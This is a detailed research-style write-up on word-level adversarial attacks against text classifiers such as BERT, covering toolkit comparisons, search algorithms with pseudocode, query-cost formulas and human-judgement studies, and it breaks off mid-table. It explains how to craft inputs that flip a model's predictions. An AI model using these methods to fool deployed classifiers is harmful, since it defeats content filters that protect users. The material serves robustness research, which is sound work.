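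In one successful example, the model rewrote "the tendency is towards more developed packaging than before" as "the tendency is to favour more developed packaging than the previous", and the victim model's prediction changed from neutral to positive. Synonym swaps would not produce this rewrite, because its grammatical structure is different. TextAttack also returns at most one adversarial example per input, while a generator can produce several.

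OpenAttack's attacks share substitutes and metrics but not search methods. This puts it between CleverHans, an earlier library for attacks on image models that keeps different attacks in separate modules, and the toolkit that Morris and colleagues deliberately built from shared components. TEAPOT, from 2019, evaluates how well attacks preserve meaning, mainly for translation models. Later frameworks include SeqAttack, for recognizing names in text, and RobustQA, for question answering, both mentioned in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024).

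### OpenAttack's test of 15 attacks

Zeng and colleagues ran all 15 attacks against a BERT classifier that was 90.31% accurate on the SST-2 test set. They used 1,000 sentences that the model had classified correctly and allowed at most 500 queries per sentence. Otherwise they kept each attack's default settings, because they found it hard to impose many common constraints on such different attacks.

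| Attack | Access and level | Success | Words changed | Similarity | Grammar errors | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Score, word | 90% | 11% | 0.87 | 4.6 | 130.5 | 5.75 |
| BERT-Attack | Score, word | 87% | 31% | 0.86 | 4.4 | 51.9 | 2.38 |
| Particle swarm | Score, word | 82% | 14% | 0.89 | 2.9 | 177.9 | 102.44 |
| PWWS | Score, word | 78% | 20% | 0.84 | 2.9 | 124.8 | 5.26 |
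| BAE | Score, word | 77% | 68% | 0.82 | 4.3 | 103.0 | 2.97 |
| SCPN | None, sentence | 68% | – | 0.56 | 2.7 | 11.0 | 3.58 |
| HotFlip | Gradient, word | 47% | 8% | 0.93 | 2.7 | 105.4 | 2.77 |
| DeepWordBug | Score, character | 46% | – | 0.73 | 6.1 | 22.0 | 0.97 |
| UAT | Gradient, word | 43% | 15% | 0.85 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| GAN | Label, sentence | 41% | – | 0.26 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Genetic | Score, word | 36% | 11% | 0.88 | 4.7 | 242.1 | 54.11 |
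| VIPER | None, character | 27% | – | 0.22 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 4.01 |
| TextBugger | Gradient, word and character | 25% | 15% | 0.61 | 7.1 | 150.0 | 8.49 |
| FD | Gradient, word | 16% | 24% | 0.85 | 3.1 | 10.9 | 34.57 |
| SEA | Label, sentence | 12% | – | 0.90 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 37.10 |

(The similarity score comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Queries and seconds are averages per text.)

These results are useful for choosing a ready-made attack, but they can't show which search is best. TextFooler beat the genetic attack by 54 points, and the two used different rules as well as different searches. BERT-Attack's result needs particular caution. Li and colleagues filtered out antonyms, whereas OpenAttack's documentation lists this filter as off by default. If Zeng and colleagues used that default, some of the 87% may be cases where the attack reversed the meaning and the classifier was right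 to change its label.

Some quality scores are also less meaningful than others. The low similarity scores for SCPN and GAN are a reason to doubt that their sentences kept the original meaning. VIPER scored even lower, at 0.22, but its characters are meant to look the same to a reader, so the score may mostly reflect the encoder's failure to recognize them. BAE's results are odd. It changed 68% of words, or about 12 in an average SST-2 sentence, which would take at least 12 edits, yet its average edit distance was only 5.4.

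Query counts predicted running time poorly. The particle swarm attack made 36% more queries than TextFooler but took 18 times as long. Running two attacks in parallel nearly halved the average time per text for both the particle swarm and the genetic attack. It slowed GAN, which was already so quick that the overhead outweighed the gain.

### The same attacks in both toolkits

Morris and colleagues also tested five of their recipes on BERT and SST-2, which allows a direct comparison between the toolkits.

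| Attack | TextAttack | OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.8% | 90% |
| Particle swarm | 91.3% | 82% |
| DeepWordBug | 81.3% | 46% |
| BAE | 66.6% | 77% |
| Genetic | 46.5% | 36% |

With about 1,000 sentences on each side, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, or about three when both rates are near 90%. All five gaps are larger. The two groups used different samples and separately trained BERT models, which probably accounts for some of the differences. Their implementations also differ, in some cases so much that the toolkits run different attacks under the same name.

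DeepWordBug is the clearest case. OpenAttack's code ranks the words, replaces one random character with a lookalike in each of the top five, and then checks once whether the label has changed. If it hasn't, the attack gives up. TextAttack's recipe tries four kinds of misspelling for each word, keeps the best and continues until it succeeds, runs out of words or reaches 30 character edits. The limit of five words is probably not the main problem. TextAttack's version changed an average of 18.9% of words, or about three words in a typical sentence. More likely, it did better because it could compare several misspellings and check the label after each word. (OpenAttack's documentation also offers swapping letters instead of using lookalikes, but in the code this option calls the wrong function and would cause an error.)

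The genetic attack succeeded more often in TextAttack than in OpenAttack, even though TextAttack had the stricter rules. The query budget is a likely explanation. If each word has ten substitutes, OpenAttack's code needs 220 queries to create its first 20 copies, 20 to check them and 209 to alter the first 19 children. That leaves 51 of the 500 queries, so the search would stop in the second of 20 possible rounds. TextAttack's genetic search has no query limit by default.

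TextAttack's genetic attack also changed an average of 20.7% of the words, although its recipe allows at most 20%. Some texts must have exceeded the limit, perhaps because of rounding in short sentences or because the search didn't check the children produced by crossover.

The budget probably limited OpenAttack's particle swarm attack as well, since TextAttack's version makes thousands of queries per sentence. TextAttack's search also has more words to choose from than the original attack. Zang and colleagues had a separate list of HowNet substitutes for each of their three datasets, and TextAttack combines the lists so that the recipe works on any dataset.

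BAE is the only one of the five that did better in OpenAttack. According to the documentation, OpenAttack's developers adapted the BAE code from BERT-Attack because the two methods are so similar, so the result may reflect some of BERT-Attack's rules. Neither group's account explains the gap of about five points for TextFooler, though differences in the similarity thresholds, the victims or the query budget could contribute.

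HotFlip has no SST-2 result in TextAttack's table, but the two toolkits' implementations of it differ even more. TextAttack's version uses gradients and beam search. OpenAttack's documented code uses no gradients, although Zeng and colleagues list the attack as gradient-based. That code goes through the sentence in order and tries each word's substitutes until the label changes. It also doesn't restore the original word after trying its substitutes, so every earlier word that has substitutes keeps the last one tried. OpenAttack's 47% therefore shouldn't count as a reproduction of Ebrahimi and colleagues' 2%.

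### How close did TextAttack come to the published numbers?

Zeng and colleagues say they confirmed their implementations by comparing results with the original ones, but they print only their own numbers. Morris and colleagues print both their own numbers and the published ones. They used 1,000 samples from each dataset except IMDB, where they used 100 because some attacks would have taken more than four days to finish 1,000. Each cell below gives the published success rate, then TextAttack's. AG News contains news articles sorted by topic.

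| Victim and dataset | Genetic | BAE | DeepWordBug | Particle swarm | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MR | – | 70.2 → 74.4 | – | – | 96.2 → 97.4 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | – | – | – | 93.8 → 96.5 | – |
| LSTM, IMDB | 97.0 → 73.0 | 73.2 → 88.8 | – | 100 → 100 | 99.7 → 100 |
| LSTM, AG News | – | – | 72.5 → 83.4 | – | 95.8 → 95.3 |
| BERT, MR | – | 48.3 → 61.5 | – | – | 86.7 → 88.7 |
| BERT, SST-2 | – | – | – | 91.2 → 91.3 | – |
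| BERT, IMDB | – | 45.9 → 55.6 | – | 98.7 → 100 | 85.0 → 100 |
| BERT, SNLI | – | – | – | 78.9 → 91.8 | 95.5 → 96.3 |
| BERT, AG News | – | – | – | – | 86.7 → 79.5 |

Nine of the 18 pairs agreed to within three points, all of them for TextFooler and particle swarm. TextAttack's success rate was higher in 14 pairs and lower in three.

The largest drop by far is for the genetic attack on an IMDB LSTM, from 97.0% to 73.0%. Morris and colleagues ran the faster variant of the attack, which uses a quicker language model with up to five words of context. This variant also compares each new word with the original word instead of the previous replacement, so repeated substitutions can't gradually move the text away from the original. They expected these stricter constraints to lower the success rate. With only 100 reviews, the 73.0% has a margin of error of about nine points, much too small to explain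 the drop.

The texts were different too. Alzantot and colleagues changed an average of 14.7% of the words in their shortened reviews, while TextAttack's version changed 4.0%. The experiment tested a stricter version of the attack on another LSTM and other reviews, so its lower success rate doesn't show that the original 97.0% was wrong.

BAE did better in TextAttack than in its published results. TextAttack's looser similarity threshold for BAE is a more likely explanation than the difference in LSTM embeddings that Morris and colleagues point out, because the threshold applies to every victim model. Garg and Ramakrishnan trained their LSTMs with counter-fitted embeddings, which should make a model more resistant to synonym swaps, while TextAttack's LSTMs used ordinary ones. That difference can't explain why BAE also did better against BERT, by 13.2 points on MR and 9.7 on IMDB.

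A more basic problem is that the IMDB row for BAE compares results from two different datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan used single sentences, while TextAttack must have used much longer texts, presumably the usual full reviews. Its attack on BERT changed an average of 3.2% of words, but changing just one word in an 18-word sentence would alter 5.6% of it.

For particle swarm, Morris and colleagues say the larger list of substitutes makes their version slightly more successful. That fits most of the results, but the 12.9-point gain on SNLI is more than slight. The recipe also has no limit on changed words, which could matter more in an eight-word sentence than in a long review. TextFooler's results on BERT were 15 points higher with IMDB but 7.2 points lower with AG News. A recipe that was too loose would tend to raise every result, so differences between the victim models seem a more likely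 cause.

These tests covered only five of TextAttack's 16 recipes, and some of the others also depart from the original attacks. For example, TextAttack's PWWS recipe uses only WordNet synonyms. In their survey, Roth and colleagues note that the original attack, by Ren and colleagues, also replaced names with names of the same type that were common in texts with a different label.

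## How does each search method work, and how many queries does it need?

Even a short sentence has far too many perturbations for an attacker to try them all. Suppose a text has W words and each word has T possible substitutes. (T is a number here, not the transformation in the earlier formula.) Every word then has T + 1 options, because it can also stay as it is. Multiplying the options for all the words and leaving out the unchanged text gives Yoo and colleagues' count of the perturbations:

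(T + 1)^W − 1

If every word in a 17-word sentence, the average length in SST-2, has 11 substitutes, the sentence has about 2.2 × 10^18 perturbations. Trying them all at 1,000 queries per second would take about 70 million years. Allowing at most four changed words reduces the number to about 36 million, which would still take ten hours for one sentence.

There is probably no efficient algorithm that always finds an adversarial example when one exists. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats the task as a version of a selection problem that is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The practical search methods are therefore heuristics, and any of them can miss an adversarial example that exists, so a failed attack doesn't prove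 that the model is robust on that input.

### Greedy search and beam search

Greedy search tries every valid substitute for every word, keeps the text with the highest score and starts again from there. Beam search does the same but keeps the best b texts at each step, where b is the beam width:

```
beam = [original text]
repeat:
    candidates = every valid one-word change to every text in beam
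    if there are no candidates: stop (the attack has failed)
    score all the candidates
    if the best one fools the model: return it
    beam = the b candidates with the highest scores
```

Beam search with a beam width of b = 1 is greedy search, and TextAttack implements greedy search this way. TextAttack's default beam width for beam search is 8. Yoo and colleagues used widths of 4 and 8 in their benchmark and let every method change each word at most once.

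That rule makes the cost easy to derive. Greedy search needs WT queries for its first step. One word is then fixed, so the second step needs (W − 1)T, the third (W − 2)T, and so on. If the search never succeeds, the total is

T × [W + (W − 1) + … + 1] = T × W(W + 1)/2

For long texts this grows in proportion to W²T, written O(W²T), which leaves out constant factors such as the ½. Beam search extends up to b texts at each step instead of one, so it needs at most b times as many queries, or O(bW²T).

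An attack that succeeds early needs far fewer queries. If a text has 20 words with 10 substitutes each and the attack succeeds on the third change, greedy search needs 10 × (20 + 19 + 18) = 570 queries, plus one for the original text.

Greedy search can miss pairs of changes that do little separately but a lot together. Liu and colleagues found a small real example of this interaction with a BERT model trained on IMDB. One replacement raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.9 millionths on its own, but by 4.8 millionths once the sentence also contained the substitute "cinema". This disproves the general rule that a replacement never has a larger effect after other replacements have been made. However, the probability stayed around 0.00003, so the example doesn't show how often greedy search misses a successful attack. Yoo and colleagues suspect that attacks on transformers, the family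 of networks that includes BERT, come close to obeying the rule.

The rule is submodularity, or diminishing returns, which means that a change never adds more to the score after other changes than it would have added before them. If this held, and if extra changes never lowered the score, greedy search would always reach at least a fixed fraction of the best possible score. It could still fail to change the model's label. For example, if the best available text scored 0.8 and greedy search reached half of that, 0.4, the model would still give the right label.

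### Ranking the words first

Greedy search spends most of its queries on words that it doesn't change. Word importance ranking avoids this by fixing the order of the words at the start:

```
order = the words, from most to least important
for each word in order:
    candidates = every valid substitute for this word in the current text
    if the best candidate beats the current text:
        current text = best candidate
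        if it fools the model: return it
stop (the attack has failed)
```

The usual rankings need one query per word. The loop then needs at most T queries for each word, so the total is at most W + WT, which is O(WT). In the example with 20 words and three changes, this is 20 + 30 = 50 queries instead of 570, if three changes are still enough.

The variants differ in how they measure importance:

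| Variant | Importance of a word | Queries for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown word | Change in score when a marker for an unrecognized word replaces it | W |
| Deletion | Change in score without the word | W |
| PWWS | Unknown-word measure, weighted by the best substitute's effect | W + WT |
| Gradient | Size of the gradient of the model's error with respect to the word | One pass through the model, forwards and back |
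| Random | None; the order is random | 0 |

DeepWordBug used the unknown-word measure and TextFooler used deletion. For words whose deletion changes the predicted label, Jin and colleagues also added the rise in the new label's probability. If deleting a word cuts the correct label's probability from 0.9 to 0.3 in a two-label task, the word's importance is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The added term can change the ranking only when there are three or more labels, because with two labels any word whose deletion changes the prediction already has a larger drop than any word whose deletion doesn't. TextAttack's code ranks words by the goal function's score alone.

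If several substitutes for a word fool the model, Jin and colleagues choose the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. This improves the quality of the result without affecting the success rate.

PWWS stands for "probability weighted word saliency". For each word i, Ren and colleagues measure its saliency S_i, which is how far the probability of the correct label falls when the word becomes unknown. They also find ΔP_i, the largest fall that any of its substitutes can cause. The priority of the word is

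H_i = ΔP_i × e^(S_i) / (e^(S_1) + … + e^(S_W))

Since S_i is a difference between probabilities, the saliencies of two words in the same text can differ by at most 1. The saliency factor can therefore be at most e (about 2.7) times larger for one word than for another, while ΔP can differ by a much larger ratio. In many texts, the order will depend mainly on which word has the most damaging substitute.

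That makes PWWS close to a greedy search that compares substitutions across all words only in its first step. Ren and colleagues also fix the substitute for each word at this stage, so their attack needs only one more query per word. In the version that Yoo and colleagues benchmarked, the search tries the substitutes again when it reaches each word, for a maximum of W + 2WT queries. TextAttack's code also multiplies the saliency factor by the best substitute's score instead of by the increase in score. This hardly matters if the original score is near zero. But if the original score is 0.40 and the best substitutes for two words reach 0.45 and 0.50, the increases differ by a factor of two while the scores differ by only 11%, so saliency has more influence.

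The gradient variant is a white-box method. TextAttack averages the gradients over the pieces of each word and adds up their absolute values. Random order needs no ranking, and researchers include it as a control to test whether the order matters.

Yang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* that, with a fixed order, changing the three top-ranked words may fail where changing only the first and third would have succeeded. Their search finds the best substitute for each word once, then repeatedly tests which of the remaining replacements works best with those already in place. Finding the substitutes takes WT queries, and combining them takes at most W(W − 1)/2. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, the maximum is 390 queries, compared with 220 for ranking by deletion and 2,100 for full greedy search.

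### A worked example

A four-word text is short enough that we can follow every query. Suppose a classifier rates "Clever plot, superb acting" positive with a probability of 0.90, so the starting score is 0.10. The attack succeeds if the score passes 0.5. Each word has two substitutes, which makes 3^4 − 1 = 80 perturbations. A constraint allows at most two changed words, leaving 8 texts with one change and 24 with two. The scores below are invented.

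| Word | Score after deleting it | Scores after replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.15 | smart 0.18, shrewd 0.28 |
| plot | 0.12 | story 0.12, storyline 0.15 |
| superb | 0.40 | splendid 0.22, terrific 0.35 |
| acting | 0.20 | performance 0.14, performing 0.20 |

The next table gives the invented scores for a second change, made after "terrific" or "shrewd" is already in the text.

| Second change | After "terrific" | After "shrewd" |
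|---|---|---|
| clever → smart | 0.40 | – |
| clever → shrewd | 0.44 | – |
| plot → story | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| plot → storyline | 0.38 | **0.62** |
| superb → splendid | – | 0.37 |
| superb → terrific | – | 0.44 |
| acting → performance | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| acting → performing | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Only one of the 32 allowed texts fools the model: "Shrewd storyline, superb acting". Every method begins with one query for the original text.

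**Ranking by deletion** uses four more queries to rank the words in the order superb, acting, clever, plot. It then uses two queries to choose "terrific" for "superb" and two more to choose "performing" for "acting", for a score of 0.43. The constraint rules out any further change, so the attack fails after 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 9 queries.

**Greedy search** scores all eight single changes and picks "terrific". It then scores the six changes to the other words and picks "shrewd", reaching 0.44. It fails after 1 + 8 + 6 = 15 queries.

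**Beam search with width 2** scores the same eight single changes but keeps two of them, "terrific" and "shrewd". Each leads to six more texts, and one of the twelve scores 0.62. The attack succeeds after 1 + 8 + 12 = 21 queries. The text with both "terrific" and "shrewd" comes up twice, so a cache would cut the model calls to 20.

PWWS also fails. If the unknown-word scores equal the deletion scores, it moves "clever" ahead of "acting" but still starts with "superb", and it ends at 0.44 like greedy search. It makes 1 + 4 + 8 + 2 + 2 = 17 queries, two of them repeats. Random order succeeds if "clever" and "plot" are the first two words it tries. The probability of this is one in six, and the attack then needs only five queries. Trying every allowed text would take 33 queries.

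The successful pair doesn't have diminishing returns, because "shrewd" alone adds 0.18 to the score and "storyline" alone adds 0.05, but together they add 0.52. Beam search with a width of 2 succeeds because "shrewd" is the second-best first change. If "splendid" had scored 0.30 instead of 0.22, it would have taken second place in the beam, and this search would also have failed.

Another remedy is to let the search undo its choices. At each step, the local search algorithm of Liu and colleagues considers replacing another word, restoring an original word, or exchanging one substitute for another. It stops when none of these changes improves the score. Trying every single-word change takes about WT queries per step. If each step must raise the score by at least a small amount ε, the search takes at most about 1/ε steps.

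In the worked example, single-word changes of this kind would also get stuck at 0.44, because restoring or altering either replacement lowers the score. The formal version of the algorithm can also drop one word's replacement and change a different word in the same step. That could turn "terrific" and "shrewd" into "shrewd" and "storyline", which is the answer.

### The genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm works on a population of p texts for at most g rounds:

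```
population = p copies of the original, each with one mutated word
repeat up to g times:
    if the best text fools the model: return it
    next population = [the best text]
    until next population has p texts:
        choose two parents, favouring high scores
        child = at each position, the word from either parent at random
        mutate one word of the child and add it to next population
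    population = next population
```

Mutation works as it does in OpenAttack's version. It picks a word at random and replaces it with the best available substitute, so each mutation is in effect a greedy step confined to one word. Each mutation takes T queries, so mutating p texts over g rounds takes about gpT queries. This formula doesn't include the length of the text, although in a longer text the same number of mutations has more words to cover.

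Alzantot and colleagues set p = 60 and g = 20, and most later work kept those values. To test whether the population helped, they also applied the mutations greedily to a single text. This succeeded on 52% of the IMDB reviews, compared with 97% for the full algorithm, but they don't say how many queries each version made.

They chose each parent with a probability proportional to its score, so a text with a score of 0.4 was four times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0.1. Morris and colleagues' recipe instead uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.3. If that is a standard softmax, the higher-scoring text would be about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

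Basic settings are easy to misreport. Part of TextAttack's documentation lists a default population of 20 and a default of 50 rounds, but the code on the same page sets a population of 60 and 20 rounds. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), which introduces the genetic attack GAversary, has a similar inconsistency. Its text describes 60 candidates per round and reports that progress stopped after 20 rounds, but its table of settings lists 20 candidates and 30 rounds. The product gp is 1,200 using the figures in the text and 600 using those in the table, so the maximum number of queries differs by a factor of two.

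GAversary also changes the algorithm itself. It stores each candidate as a list of replacements instead of a full text. It mutates each starting text five times instead of once, so the search begins further from the original. It draws on a different set of substitutes, because it hides the target word and looks for words whose vectors suit the four words on either side.

TextAttack also includes an improved genetic algorithm, which can replace the word at the same position up to five times. This lets it revise an early choice, which greedy search can't do under the usual limit of one change per position.

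### Particle swarm optimization

Particle swarm optimization also works on a population of texts, called particles, but it records the best version each one has reached so far. The algorithm originally moved points through continuous space. Zang and colleagues adapted it to text by treating each word position as a dimension and using the "velocity" in that dimension to determine how likely the word is to change.

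1. Make p copies of the original text and replace one random word in each. Give every position in every copy a random velocity between −V_max and V_max.
2. Score each text. Record the best version of each one so far (its individual best) and the best text found by the whole swarm (the global best). Stop if any text fools the model.
3. Update the velocities.
4. With probability P_i, move each text toward its individual best, copying some of its words.
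5. With probability P_g, move each text toward the global best in the same way.
6. Mutate some of the texts and return to step 2.

The velocity v at one position changes according to

v ← ωv + (1 − ω) × [I(individual best, current) + I(global best, current)]

where I compares the two texts' words at that position, and is 1 if they are the same and −1 if they differ. The probability of copying the word in steps 4 and 5 is 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

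As printed, this formula works against the search. If the current word differs from both best texts, the velocity falls, and so does the chance of copying the better word. With ω = 0.8 and a starting velocity of zero, the new velocity would be −0.4 and the probability of copying would drop from 50% to 40%. This looks like a sign error, since swapping the two values of I produces the attraction that Zang and colleagues describe.

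The other settings change over the 20 rounds. The inertia ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the old velocity matters less each round. P_i also falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while P_g rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the texts mostly explore around their own best versions early on and later gather around the best text in the swarm. The probability of mutation is 1 minus twice the share of words already changed, so a text with a quarter of its words changed mutates half the time, and one with half its words changed doesn't mutate at all.

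Zang and colleagues set V_max to 1, which keeps the probability of copying a word between 27% and 73%. TextAttack's documentation attributes a value of 3 to "the original paper", perhaps a different version. A value of 3 widens the range to 5–95%, so the texts can move much more strongly toward the best ones.

The query count also depends on the implementation. Zang and colleagues describe mutation as replacing a random word, which needs no queries until the next scoring step. By that description, 60 texts and 20 rounds would take only about 1,200 queries. In Yoo and colleagues' version, mutation generates every possible one-word change to a text and then samples one. Scoring all those changes takes up to WT queries per text in each round, which gives their figure of O(gpWT). TextAttack's version draws on Zang and colleagues' code as well as their paper, so the original code may have done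 the same.

A GitHub user reported another possible discrepancy in TextAttack, in which the search passes two texts to its movement function in the reverse of the expected order. If so, the movement would start from the best text and copy in words from the current one. The result would still mix the two texts, but a high probability of copying would preserve the current text instead of changing it.

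The newer LEAP variant keeps the overall procedure but changes several formulas. According to TextAttack's source code, LEAP draws the initial velocities from a Lévy flight, a random process with many small steps and a few very large ones, and gives each text its own inertia.

### What the methods cost

The table below applies these formulas to texts of 20 and 200 words, assuming that every word has 10 valid substitutes, any number of words may change, and the attack never succeeds. The population-based methods use 60 texts and 20 rounds.

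| Method | Growth in queries | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion or unknown word | O(WT) | 220 | 2,200 |
| PWWS, as benchmarked | O(WT) | 420 | 4,200 |
| Greedy search | O(W²T) | 2,100 | 201,000 |
| Beam search, width 8 | O(bW²T) | 15,400 | 1,594,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | O(gpT) | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | O(gpWT) | 240,000 | 2,400,000 |

The genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimization, and ranked search with a random order all make random choices, so running them again may fool the victim model on different inputs. The other methods are deterministic and give the same result each time if the victim model and settings stay the same.

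In these worst cases, greedy search needs more queries than the genetic algorithm for texts of 49 words or more. Most real attacks stop long before the worst case. If greedy search needs three changes to fool the model on the 200-word text, it makes about 6,000 queries, half the genetic algorithm's maximum. Constraints also remove many substitutes before the victim model receives them, which lowers the effective value of T. The formulas are a better guide to how query counts grow with text length than to how many queries an attack will need on a given dataset, which researchers have to measure.

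### Why crossover can break the rules

These query counts are only comparable if all the methods search the same set of texts. Greedy, beam and ranked search check that each new text is in the set before they query the model, but a population-based search can leave the set if it doesn't check the texts that crossover produces. In the genetic attack, for example, crossover can produce a text that exceeds the 20% limit on changed words.

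Crossover preserves a minimum similarity between each new word and the original, because every word in a child comes from the same position in one of its parents. But it may break rules about the whole text. For example, if the original phrase is "a warm and friendly film", one parent might have "a cordial and friendly film" and the other "a warm and cordial film". Both are acceptable, but their child could be "a cordial and cordial film", which a language-model check would probably reject.

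Not checking a limit on the number of changes during the search can make the search space much larger. The 17-word sentence with 11 substitutes per word has about 36 million perturbations with at most four changes, but about 5.6 trillion with up to eight, roughly 157,000 times as many. A greedy search that checks the limit can't visit any of the additional perturbations, though a search that doesn't check it would still visit very few.

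The original papers partly dealt with this by checking the final result. Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it exceeded the limit on changed words, and Zang and colleagues discarded any example that exceeded theirs. Unchecked crossover therefore couldn't raise their success rates by breaking that limit. It may have lowered them, if the search stopped at a text with too many changes when it could have gone on to find a valid one. Zang and colleagues' other rules apply to individual words, so crossover is fairly unlikely to break them. The risk is greater in the genetic attack, which uses its language model only to choose the mutated word and doesn't check the rest of the child.

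Yoo and colleagues' version tests each child against all the constraints. If the child fails, the search repeats the crossover up to 20 times, and if every attempt fails, it uses a randomly chosen parent. TextAttack has a similar check for particle swarm moves, which leaves the text unchanged if 20 retries fail. Both checks are now on by default. They need no queries to the victim model, but they take time and can make the population less varied. If only one child in ten were valid, 20 attempts would all fail about 12% of the time, and the search would copy a parent instead.

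## Did TextFooler beat the genetic attack by searching better?

TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's, at 99.7% to 97.0% on IMDB and 95.8% to 70.0% on SNLI, but better searching was probably not the reason. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, by Morris and colleagues, compared the two searches under the same rules and against the same type of victim, a BERT classifier for movie-review sentences. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often, 95.0% of the time to TextFooler's 91.1%. When the rules were strict enough for human judges to agree that the changes preserved meaning, neither search succeeded more than 12% of the time.

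### What the original comparison could support

Jin and colleagues seem to have copied the genetic attack's figures from Alzantot and colleagues, and an early draft of their paper, *TextFool*, all but confirms it. *TextFool* explains that nobody had released the trained models that earlier attacks targeted, so it could offer only an "indirect comparison" using the same type of model. The draft and the final paper report identical success rates.

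Jin and colleagues also reported that TextFooler changed a smaller share of the words in IMDB reviews than the genetic attack did, 5.1% compared with 14.7%. But their reviews averaged 215 words, while Alzantot and colleagues had cut theirs to 100. TextFooler therefore changed about 11 words per review and the genetic attack at most about 15, so the relative gap is much smaller in words than in percentages.

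The TextFooler paper reports one controlled test of its search, which replaced the word importance ranking with a random order and kept the share of changed words the same. On MR, BERT's accuracy after the attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3%, so the success rate fell from 86.6% to about 21%. The ranking is much better than a random order when the number of changes is limited, but the test doesn't show how it compares with a genetic search.

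Another of their tests removed only the sentence-similarity check and left the search unchanged. TextFooler's success rate on MR rose six percentage points, to about 93%, and its average number of queries fell from 166 to 131.

It is unclear which search produced the published numbers. The draft describes ranking words by replacing each with an unknown-word marker, while the final paper describes deleting each word instead. Both versions report the same accuracies and query counts on MR for all three victim models, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

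### How much looser were TextFooler's rules?

Morris and colleagues give the minimum cosine similarity between an original word and its replacement as 0.5 for TextFooler and 0.75 for the genetic attack. Neither number matches the original papers exactly.

For TextFooler, they use the 0.5 that the developers of TextAttack found in the released code, not the 0.7 stated in the paper.

The genetic attack limits the distance between word vectors, not their cosine. For two vectors u and v of length 1, with an angle θ between them,

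‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so any limit on distance is also a limit on cosine similarity. The attack's limit is 0.5. If this refers to the squared distance, the minimum cosine is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, which is the figure that Morris and colleagues give. The genetic recipe in TextAttack also applies the limit to the squared distance. But Alzantot and colleagues describe it as an ordinary Euclidean distance, in which case the minimum is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875.

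| Attack and source of the threshold | Minimum cosine | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, released code | 0.5 | 60° |
| TextFooler, paper | 0.7 | 46° |
| Genetic attack, squared distance | 0.75 | 41° |
| Genetic attack, ordinary distance | 0.875 | 29° |

TextFooler's word rule is looser than the genetic attack's, whichever values are right. Most of its other rules are looser too, except that it checks parts of speech and sentence similarity.

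### What human judges thought of the changes

Meeting a threshold doesn't show whether a reader would accept the resulting text. Morris and colleagues describe four kinds of requirement (semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion) and count an adversarial example as successful only if it also meets the ones that suit the attacker's purpose.

A change that keeps the meaning can still alter the correct label. For example, if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" could change the correct answer.

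Attacks that swap synonyms are supposed to meet all four requirements. Morris and colleagues checked whether they do by studying TextFooler's attacks on BERT (using IMDB, Yelp and MR) and the genetic attack on an LSTM (using IMDB). They left out overlap because software can measure it easily. For the studies with human judges, they randomly drew 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten answers per example from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

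**Meaning.** The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set the threshold at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

Some of TextFooler's changes reverse the meaning of the text. In one example, a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and the prediction changed from positive to negative. A classifier that changes its prediction in such cases may not be wrong.

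Earlier human studies had been more favourable, perhaps because they asked a different question. Jin and colleagues had two judges label each altered sentence as similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar, and TextFooler scored 0.91 out of 1 on MR. Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to call two sentences similar when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ.

The wording may not be the only reason, because Jin and colleagues asked the same question in the early draft and reported a much lower similarity score on MR, 0.67. The grammar rating for the altered sentences was also lower in the draft, at 3.31 out of 5 compared with 4.01 in the final paper, while the rating for the original sentences was 4.22 in both. The automatic results on MR didn't change between the versions, and neither version explains the higher human ratings.

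The Mechanical Turk ratings also have weaknesses. On average, only 5.09 of the ten workers chose the most popular of the five answers, compared with about 3.8 if everyone had answered at random. Morris and colleagues hired workers with good records but didn't include easy test questions to catch careless ones, though they recommend such questions for future surveys. Averages over hundreds of answers are still informative, but the rating of any single example is less so.

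TextFooler got the higher rating despite its looser word rule. Morris and colleagues suspect that its sentence-similarity check helped. The genetic attack also packed its changes into shorter texts, and its word-distance check allowed a series of replacements to drift away from the original word. The two attacks also targeted different models, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. A larger search space makes success easier, but it doesn't necessarily make the average successful example worse, because the rating depends on which texts the search returns.

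Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, to count errors before and after each attack. The altered text had more errors than the original in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, the number of errors like "a grates" (an indefinite article before a plural) rose from 20 to 294, and the number like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328.

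**Suspicion.** Workers saw a shuffled mix of original and TextFooler-altered sentences from MR and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. This doesn't mean that they caught 69.2% of the altered sentences:

| | Judged real | Judged altered |
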